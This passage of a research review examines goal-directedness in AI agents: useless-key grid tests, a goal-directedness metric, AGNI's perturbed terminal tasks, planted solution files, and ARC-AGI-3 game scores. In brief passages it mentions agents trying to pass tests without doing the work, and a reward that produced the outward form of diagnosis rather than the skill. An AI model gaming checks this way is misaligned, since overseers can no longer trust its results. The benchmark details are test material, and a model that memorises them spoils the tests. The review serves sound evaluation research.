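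Only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal, so the 75% of those that went toward the key made up roughly 2% of all moves. The 75% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the key lies in a side corridor, for example, almost any wrong turn may lead toward it, and even an agent with no interest in keys would produce a high percentage.

On the grid with two equal paths, an agent choosing at random would take the key half the time. The reported percentages fit 49 or 98 runs rather than the stated 100. If there were 98 runs, the agent took the key in 66 of them, and random choice would give a result that far from half only about once in a thousand times. If there were 49 runs, random choice would give a result as far from half as the reported one about once in fifty times.

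But the agent might favour one path for some other reason, such as a habit of trying right first, then down. A better baseline is how often it crosses the same cell when the key isn't there. Arghal and colleagues ran the grid without the key but don't report this number, so the preference for the key is plausible but not established.

The researchers also say that the key lowered the success rate on this grid. The drop from 75.5% to 71.4% is four runs out of 98, with a standard error of about six percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. Runs with and without the key shared 65.6% of their cells on average, which the researchers count as low, but any agent that chooses at random between two equal paths will often take different ones on different runs.

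### A script or a hedge

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. Many tasks do reward fetching keys. For example, in some tasks in MiniHack, a collection of game-like environments for testing agents, the goal is in a locked room and the agent must find the key. A model trained on enough text about such games might collect a key because that is the usual next step.

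A rigid script can't be the whole explanation, because the agent left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door. Taking it can also be a reasonable hedge. The prompt explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must have the key before it can open a door. Suppose the agent gives probability p to there being a door it has overlooked. Fetching the key now costs c extra moves, and going back for it later would cost r. Taking the key saves moves on average if

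p · r > c.

When the two paths are equally long, c is zero, so the slightest doubt about whether the key is needed justifies taking it. If getting the key takes two extra moves and going back for it later would take ten, p must be above 0.2 to justify the detour. A probability that high is hard to justify when the whole grid is visible.

A perfectly consistent hedger would therefore always take the key when doing so had no downside and almost never when the downside was large. The agent took it 67.3% of the time in the first case, which is less than hedging predicts, and 17% in the second. An agent with a mild attraction to keys would also take them more often when there was no downside, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show whether the agent was hedging.

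An experimenter could tell the agent that the grid has no doors and that keys do nothing. If the agent was hedging, it should lose interest in the key. A more useful test would make spoons open doors and keys useless, then put both objects in a grid without doors. An agent following a script from games would still go for the key, while a hedging agent would take the spoon. An agent that took the spoon might be following the prompt too literally, but at least its behaviour would depend on the rules of this task. This would still test only one step, which is different from removing the value of the final outcome.

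### The model's picture of the grid

The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the model's activations. One probe took a cell's coordinates and the activations from just before the model began to reason, and correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells. A linear probe, which can only use weighted sums of the activations, reached 39% at best.

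The resulting map is blurry. Arghal and colleagues report that on the largest grids, the probe recognised the goal's true cell 87% of the time, but only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal were correct, or about twelve supposed goals per grid. Some of the blur may come from the probe, because the researchers repeated rare types of cell in its training data until they were as common as the most frequent type. This encourages a probe to use the rare labels too often. The probe's single best guess was less than two cells from the goal on average.

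The probe identified 75% of cells correctly before the model reasoned and 60% after. But a second probe, which predicted ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning were more informative, although the probe got only 7.3% of five-move sequences right, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid toward choosing its next move.

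The researchers then checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so they attribute many failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. At every grid size, the agent's moves matched the true grid better than the decoded one, so the decoded map can't be a faithful record of what the model took the grid to be. In mazes, the map explained only 37.4% of mistakes, and luck could account for much of that because there are just three wrong moves to choose from.

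It's also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. The researchers took activations from a run with the agent or goal in a different place and inserted them into a single layer, which didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Inserting them into all layers at once did change the move, but this is close to showing the model a different grid. The evidence that a map guides the model's actions is therefore weaker than for the random-walk taxi model, whose turns changed when experimenters edited its position.

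### Separating inability from lack of pursuit

An agent that wanders may be unable to find the way, or it may have the necessary skills and not use them. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1 Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and headed toward dead ends they had already seen. The researchers left these grids out of the main study, partly because they couldn't easily tell inability from a failure to pursue the goal.

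Everitt and colleagues designed their measure of goal-directedness to separate the two. They first test a model's component skills one at a time, then calculate how well a model with those skills could do on a larger task, and finally compare this with its actual result:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0]).

Here E[R_π] is the model's average result, E[R_0] is the average from random choices, and E[R_c] is the best average possible with the model's measured skills.

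In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for one measurement and 0.45 cm for the average of four.

To estimate E[R_c], the researchers separately asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which added errors from this record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, then GD = (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

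In a second task, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another version, it also has to build the towers while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts distracting text from Wikipedia. A final task combines this with measuring the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of them didn't make full use of their skills, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so.

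The longer context of the larger task doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers led Gemini models through the same steps one by one in a single long context, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The scores also differed from success on the task. No model built the two towers perfectly in the version with random disturbances, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to the maximum because they did about as well as their component skills allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the others on the larger task.

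In another test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is close to persistence as Nagel defined it. Except among the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores also rebuilt more. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, but the model still performed well below what its skills allowed.

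These tasks are too easy for comparing current models. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the measure, reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95%. It also points out that the method needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where results on the parts predict results on the whole task.

Low scores also have more than one possible explanation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, so a model that measures once could be pursuing speed as well as height. It could also be following a learned routine of measuring everything once and then building. Taking many measurements isn't clear evidence of effort either, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

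Testing component skills first could still improve the useless-key test. On each grid, an experimenter could ask GPT-OSS-20B whether there is a door and how many moves fetching the key would add. If the model answered both questions correctly and still went out of its way for the key, it probably would not be misreading the grid or taking the key in case it had overlooked a door.

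## Terminal agents that meet unexpected obstacles and unexpected help

An experimenter can easily place a useless key in a small grid, where they can list every step the agent might take. This is harder on a real computer. A terminal agent types commands and reads their output, and it relies on many things that aren't in its instructions, such as where files are, which programs it can run and how they behave. If an experimenter changes one of these at random, the agent may not need it and may never notice the change.

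In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) take runs that succeeded, identify what those runs relied on, and break it. Their system for this, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 at every stage.

### Breaking one assumption

Suppose a task requires the agent to produce a file, and successful agents save it in a directory called "workspace". GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then studies the attempts and lists the assumptions about the computer that they relied on, such as that the agent can write to the workspace directory. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false and edits the environment, in this case by making the directory read-only. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.

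GPT-5.5 also writes an adapted solution, which might, for example, restore write access before saving the file. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment and keeps the new task only if the old solution fails and the adapted one works. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts without knowing about the change. At least one must succeed, the agent must adapt to the change in every successful attempt, and no attempt may try to pass the tests without doing the work.

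These checks ensure that each change is new to the strategy, at least for GPT-5.5. The changes also affected the other models that Singh and colleagues tested. Between 90.7% and 99.0% of attempts encountered the changed part of the environment, and at most 2.7% of successes avoided it.

However, the requirement that GPT-5.5 can recover removes every obstacle that the model failed to overcome in eight attempts, which probably inflates its results. The requirement may also favour obstacles with well-known remedies.

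### How much success the models lose

Singh and colleagues compare three success rates: P_base on the original task, P_novel on the changed task, and P_disc on the changed task when the instructions announce the change without suggesting a remedy. The adaptation gap is P_base − P_novel, as before, and they add two further measures:

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel,

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

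The experiments covered seven models, with five attempts at each task, on 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. On the Endless Terminals pairs, average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 30.7 points. Announcing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, which makes the disclosure gain roughly 22 points and would bring success back to about 75%.

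The average gap was 26.0 points on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2 partly because the models' initial success rate was lower there, at 56.2%. They lost 29% of their successes on that benchmark, compared with 37% on Endless Terminals and 41% on TB-Lite. Singh and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a mix of low-, medium- and high-difficulty changes, so none of these figures measures how often an ordinary change to a computer would make an agent fail.

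The table gives the results for Endless Terminals. Its last column shows how many runs on changed tasks included at least one retry, meaning the agent repeated a failed approach or varied it only superficially.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Runs with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
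| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points worse on the changed ones. The same reversal appears on Terminal-Bench 2, so it is probably real. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also change places in the table, but not on either of the other two sets. How well a model does a task evidently doesn't fully predict how well it copes when the task changes, although the same three models were weakest on both the original and the changed tasks.

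### From noticing a change to acting on it

To see where agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on changed tasks. An agent recognises a change when it treats an observation as unexpected. It diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and it revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

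GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. Grok-4.20 was also about four times as likely to retry an approach that had failed. It therefore seems to struggle mostly with working out what the unexpected result means and what to do about it.

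A revision counts only if it works, so an agent that tries three sensible alternatives without success gets no credit. The 47.1% revision figure therefore understates how often Grok-4.20 changed course. The labels also rely partly on what an agent writes, so a model that works out the cause without writing it down may appear not to have diagnosed it.

GPT-5.5 also ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and shrank its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals with its reasoning turned off. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 shows that noticing a change isn't enough, but not how much of the difference between them comes from the models themselves.

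Even a strong model can detect a problem without finding its cause. In one changed task, the agent had to count lines containing certain words in log files, but the files were encoded in UTF-16 instead of UTF-8, so an ordinary search found nothing and gave no error. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5 also identified the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated similar searches and then reported that the words weren't there.

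### Obstacles with familiar remedies

Most of AGNI's changes probably appeared in some form in the model's training data, even though the agent's strategy didn't account for them. Many manuals and forum posts, for example, explain what to do when a directory is read-only; the error message identifies the problem, and one standard command usually fixes it. GPT-5.5 invents the changes, and its guidance suggests common problems such as missing tools, altered permissions and different text encodings. When GPT-5.5 rated the final changes for plausibility, it classed 72% as at least recognisable from real computer systems.

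An agent that restores write access may therefore be choosing a learned remedy that suits the failure, which is feedback-guided selection rather than route construction. The high recovery fraction fits this explanation, since agents regain most of the lost success when they are told what has changed but not how to deal with it. They usually seem able to produce a remedy once the problem is identified.

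On average, about nine points of the gap remain after the announcement, but these may not reflect poor adaptation. A changed task often takes more work than the original, so even an agent that knows exactly what has changed has more chances to make a mistake.

AGNI provides good evidence against a fixed repertoire. The agent receives the same instructions in both environments, so if it restores write access only where saving fails, its behaviour depends on what happened. An agent could still get past some obstacles by trying common remedies one after another without understanding the cause. Agents that got past the obstacle after diagnosing it completed the task in 57% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 16% to 70% for those that got past it without a diagnosis. Every model did better with a diagnosis, which suggests that identifying the cause helps, although some obstacles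 may be easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. They trained one version on 8,000 ordinary tasks and another on 4,000 of those tasks plus 4,000 altered ones. For a third version, they paired each ordinary task in the training set with an altered variant of it.

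They also trained a version on ordinary tasks with ECHO, a method that also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. The table shows success on the Endless Terminals pairs, none of which were in the training data. The last column is success on the changed tasks divided by success on the original ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
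|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, half altered, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, half altered, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |

Ordinary GRPO training made the model better at the tasks but no better at maintaining that success when the tasks were altered. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones raised success on altered tasks from 11.1% to 27.6%, while success on the original tasks stayed almost the same. So general improvement at terminal work can't explain the gain.

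The gain could still come from a wider repertoire. The same kinds of change appear in training and in the test, because GPT-5.5 produced both sets with the same guidance. A model that had encountered many read-only directories during training could learn to check permissions and restore write access, and then repeat those steps in a new task. Singh and colleagues kept the test tasks out of training but didn't hold out whole kinds of change. To distinguish a wider repertoire from adaptive goal pursuit, one could, for example, train on changed permissions and missing tools and test only on changed text encodings.

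The result on TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, gives little support to the idea that the model learned to adapt in general. Success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 4.1% with unpaired training and to 5.0% with paired training. The first gain is equivalent to fewer than two of the 118 tasks. However, Qwen3-8B may have been too weak at TB-Lite for an improvement in how it adapts to show.

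ECHO complicates the explanation that models succeed on changed tasks because they have learned a wider repertoire. It reached 26.3% on these tasks without training on any that AGNI had altered, although ordinary tasks also contain failures it could have learned from. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help a model detect unexpected output. But ECHO kept a smaller share of its success than the models trained on altered tasks, so that training probably added something more, such as particular remedies or a better way to look for them.

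Singh and colleagues tried to teach the second of these more directly by requiring the model to label each command by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Training with these labels on the paired tasks raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. They then added a small reward for trying new fixes after a failure that the model had labelled as needing diagnosis or revision. The model used one of those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward, like the written procedure for causal experiments described earlier, produced the outward form of diagnosis more easily than the skill.

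### Solutions in plain view

An agent has to respond when an obstacle interrupts its plan, but it can ignore unexpected help and carry on. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with unexpected help by putting a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment.

They used three sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench, an earlier version of the set that Singh and colleagues used, covers general work at the command line, and SWE-Bench Verified asks agents to fix problems in real software projects. In both, the solution was in a file in the agent's working directory. AppWorld contains everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as sending messages or paying friends. Its available commands included one that, according to its description, "returns the complete solution to this task".

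Engländer and colleagues recorded how often an agent saw the solution and how often it used the solution in any way, such as opening the file or running the command. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A they had trained further on terminal tasks. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs in which the agent saw the solution, then the share in which the agent used it.

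| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. This is clearly true for SWE-Bench Verified and AppWorld but less clear for Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution file in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it, and GPT-OSS-120B in about 46%. It is still surprising that agents left so many of these files unopened, because the Terminal-Bench prompt told them to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task.

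In a harder version, the experimenters encrypted the solution and added a hint file explaining how to decrypt it. This is somewhat like the folder named after six random letters, because the agent has to combine two things it finds during the task. GPT-OSS-120B interacted with the encrypted file in only 19.6% of runs and completed 37.9% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% when there was no planted solution.

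### Tools, reasoning and training

Many harnesses give agents a file-editing tool in addition to a plain command line. On SWE-Bench Verified, adding this tool reduced GPT-OSS-120B's use of the planted solutions from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The agents also solved more tasks with the editor, so they may have needed less help. But agents that used a solution typically did so in the first quarter of the run, when they could hardly have known how difficult the task would be. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the tool prompts a learned routine in which the agent starts editing instead of looking around.

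More reasoning had the opposite effect on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 11.1% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37.1% at high effort. It also saw the solution more often at high effort, but that explains only part of the increase, since its rate of use after seeing the file rose from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed close to zero at every effort level. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to explore and investigate every file also raised its use of the Terminal-Bench solutions, from 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt to 37.1%.

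Engländer and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training one version of Command A on a broad range of terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. On new AppWorld tasks, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% vs. 34.5%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (3.7% vs. 6.3%). With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks. Narrow training seems to have made behaviour less flexible, as with the agents that learned to experiment by imitation.

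Practice on similar tasks doesn't always have this effect. On SWE-Bench Verified, a version of Command A trained on software tasks used the solutions in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on terminal tasks. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, including removing and restoring files partway through a task, but none raised the rate of use.

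### Whether using the answer looked like cheating

An agent might recognise a planted solution and leave it alone because copying it looks like cheating. A low rate of use would then reflect good behaviour rather than inattention.

Engländer and colleagues checked for something similar by having GLM-4.7 read what GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 had written in the three turns after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the solution in 50.0% of them and mentioned it without planning to look at it in another 44.6%.

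This check doesn't rule out that some agents avoided the ready-made answer because they thought copying it would be cheating. GLM-4.7 had to choose from five categories, none of which covered this reason, and it could judge only what the agents wrote. The prompts also told agents to complete the task "all by yourself". The instruction was meant to stop them from asking the user for help, but a model could take it as a reason to avoid a ready-made answer.

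Renaming the file gives better evidence about whether agents avoided the solution because they objected to copying. GPT-OSS-120B used the Terminal-Bench solution in 37.5% of runs when it was in README.md, a common name for introductory notes, and in 37.1% when it was in solution.sh. Opening the file counted as using it, and an agent can't object to copying an answer before it knows the file contains one. If many agents had avoided solution.sh because they objected to copying, they should have opened README.md more often, unless its less interesting name reduced openings by about as much.

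The effect of a reminder also points to inattention. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked, just after seeing the file, whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task, its rate of use rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. The question didn't permit copying an answer, so the agent had probably just overlooked the file in some of the runs without the reminder. Telling it to find and run the solution raised the rate to 95%, but that fits either explanation, because the instruction both draws attention to the file and permits its use.

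The case is weaker for AppWorld. The command there openly offered the complete solution, so using it looked the most like cheating, and agents used it the least. But when agents saw the command and didn't use it, GPT-OSS-120B failed to mention it in 78.3% of cases and GLM-4.7 in 99.6%. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone app its plan needed. The agents seem more likely to have overlooked the command than refused it, but a better test would plant help that an agent could have no reason to refuse, such as a colleague's note that a data file has moved.

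GPT-OSS-120B also coped poorly with AGNI's obstacles, but stronger models often recognised an obstacle and found a way past it. None of those stronger models were tested with planted solutions, so we don't yet know whether they would also overlook help that their plans didn't require.

### Sampling and investigating

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), offers a general reason why agents might ignore what they find. It argues that current agents vary their behaviour by sampling and don't investigate. An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so the function from context to the next token stays fixed too. Higher randomness, repeated attempts, search and retrieval change the agent's outputs or its context, but they don't update a model of the environment.

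Amayuelas and colleagues draw on earlier reinforcement learning research to set out four requirements for calling an agent curious. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes during the task, and choose actions partly for what it will learn from them. It must also keep what it has learned after the original observations have left its context. For open-ended research, they add that the agent must choose for itself what to investigate.

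They illustrate the difference with an agent that studies a new material. An agent that only samples thinks up hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that best tells them apart.

AGNI's results count against the idea that current agents only sample. A model with fixed weights can still respond to feedback through its context, and random variation can't explain why a successful agent restores write access only where saving fails. Amayuelas and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by accepting that learning from context may satisfy the requirements to predict and to update. They say that agents fall short mainly in choosing actions for the information they would provide and in keeping what they learn.

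They say that the system WorldLLM meets all four requirements without changing its weights, because it keeps hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them in light of what happens, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions. So even on their own account, fixed weights can't be the decisive problem. The requirement to keep knowledge beyond the context is also separate from whether an agent adapts during a single task, since a person who forgot everything each evening could still find a good way around a locked door in the afternoon.

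The planted solutions fit their argument better, and they cite Engländer and colleagues in support of it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 37.1% of single runs, but it did so at least once in ten runs on 82.5% of the tasks. Whether it looked at the file therefore depended partly on chance. But Engländer and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and found that it hardly affected how often the agent used the solution. More reasoning and a reminder to think about what it had seen both had large effects. So the rate depends on how the agent processes its observations as well as on chance.

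These experiments also didn't measure whether agents improve their predictions, although Amayuelas and colleagues conclude from them that agents don't. An agent could predict its environment's responses well and still leave a file unopened, or open every file out of habit and learn very little. Agents in the hidden-rule benchmarks did learn new rules from cases they invented, although they were slow to give those rules up.

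To test whether an agent acts in order to learn, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering it several actions that are about equally useful for the task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. Neither of the two studies ran this test. GPT-5.4-mini gathered information when it inspected the raw bytes of the log files, but it also needed that information to finish the job. Amayuelas and colleagues say that if no such test has been run and we can't see how a system makes its predictions, we should conclude that curiosity has not been demonstrated. The evidence supports this conclusion better than their stronger headline claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

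## ARC-AGI-3 and its unfamiliar games

Many of the obstacles that terminal agents meet have well-known remedies, which a model may already have learned. A newly invented game with no instructions gives the model less learned knowledge to rely on. ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started, released 25 such games on 25 March 2026 and held back another 110 for testing. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers made them.

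### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, selects a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine the mechanics the player has met so far.

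A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such game, ls20, in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Players have to discover all of this by trying things.

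ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public, who received no instructions either, and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, and a typical person might not solve them all.

### Keeping the games new

The designers wanted the games to depend only on what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and symmetries, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters or numbers, and green doesn't stand for "go". They also contain no recognisable pictures, such as keys, which a model like the one in the grid-world tests might collect out of habit.

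Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers considered two new games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions had 300 lines each, a joint program of 300 lines or fewer would mean that the games were too similar.

This is a sensible check on whether a solution to one game carries over to another. But it compares the new games only with one another, so it can't show that they are unlike the older games in a model's training text. Even if two games need different solutions, a model could find both by the same method, such as pressing each key once and noting what changes.

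### Scoring by the number of actions

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with people who were also playing for the first time. The designers rank everyone who finished the level by number of actions and take the middle person as the baseline, such as the third of five. If the baseline for level l is h_l actions and the agent took a_l, its score is

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²).

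Unfinished levels score zero. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. In practice, the second agent would probably score nothing, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median number of human actions.

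Later levels count for more. The score for a game with n levels is

E = (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. If an agent matches the baseline on level 1 of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck, it scores (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/21, or about 11%.

Counting actions penalises blind guessing because every guess uses an action, and squaring the ratio makes the penalty steeper. The designers also aimed to exclude levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they accepted some lucky wins on the introductory levels. More selective trial and error had some success in a 2025 preview contest. The winning entry learned to predict which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58%.

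Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent that has learned enough of the rules can try out thousands of moves in its own model of the game without raising its action count.

A score of 100% is above the human average, because the baseline comes only from people who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

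### From under 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games, known as the semi-private set. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

The table combines figures that Zeng and colleagues collected with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and in Faisal's (2026) news report on the foundation's December announcement, in *ARC Prize 2026*. Each date is that of the model's release or of ARC Prize's result.

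| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | n/a |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | n/a |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | n/a |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | n/a |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

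ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The model's Standard score is much lower, so the 97.7% was presumably obtained with the adapter.

Some widely repeated comparisons used scores from two different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the harness where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

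Many smaller models still can't play these games. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier sets of static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. It scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen evidently isn't enough to play these games, which fits the earlier finding that models use experimental results better than they choose experiments.

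### Taking a new game for an old one

The early failures are informative because ARC Prize published the models' moves alongside their written reasoning. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

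Most often, the models saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to reproduce a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it. But it never combined the two to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

The models also repeatedly described the new games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It then used actions to test rules that ls20 didn't have. ARC Prize concludes that such analogies came to dominate the models' choice of actions.

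That behavior fits a model drawing on a learned repertoire, but the replays don't quite establish that this is the cause. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its ordinary runs, so ARC Prize relied on separate runs that prompted it to describe its interpretation of the game. That prompt may itself encourage comparisons with other games, and a model could mention Breakout without acting on the idea. An experimenter could redraw ls20 so that it no longer resembled Breakout, without changing its rules, and check whether the model stopped wasting those actions.

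Models sometimes won a level without correctly inferring its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them, apparently because its first win had reinforced the theory.

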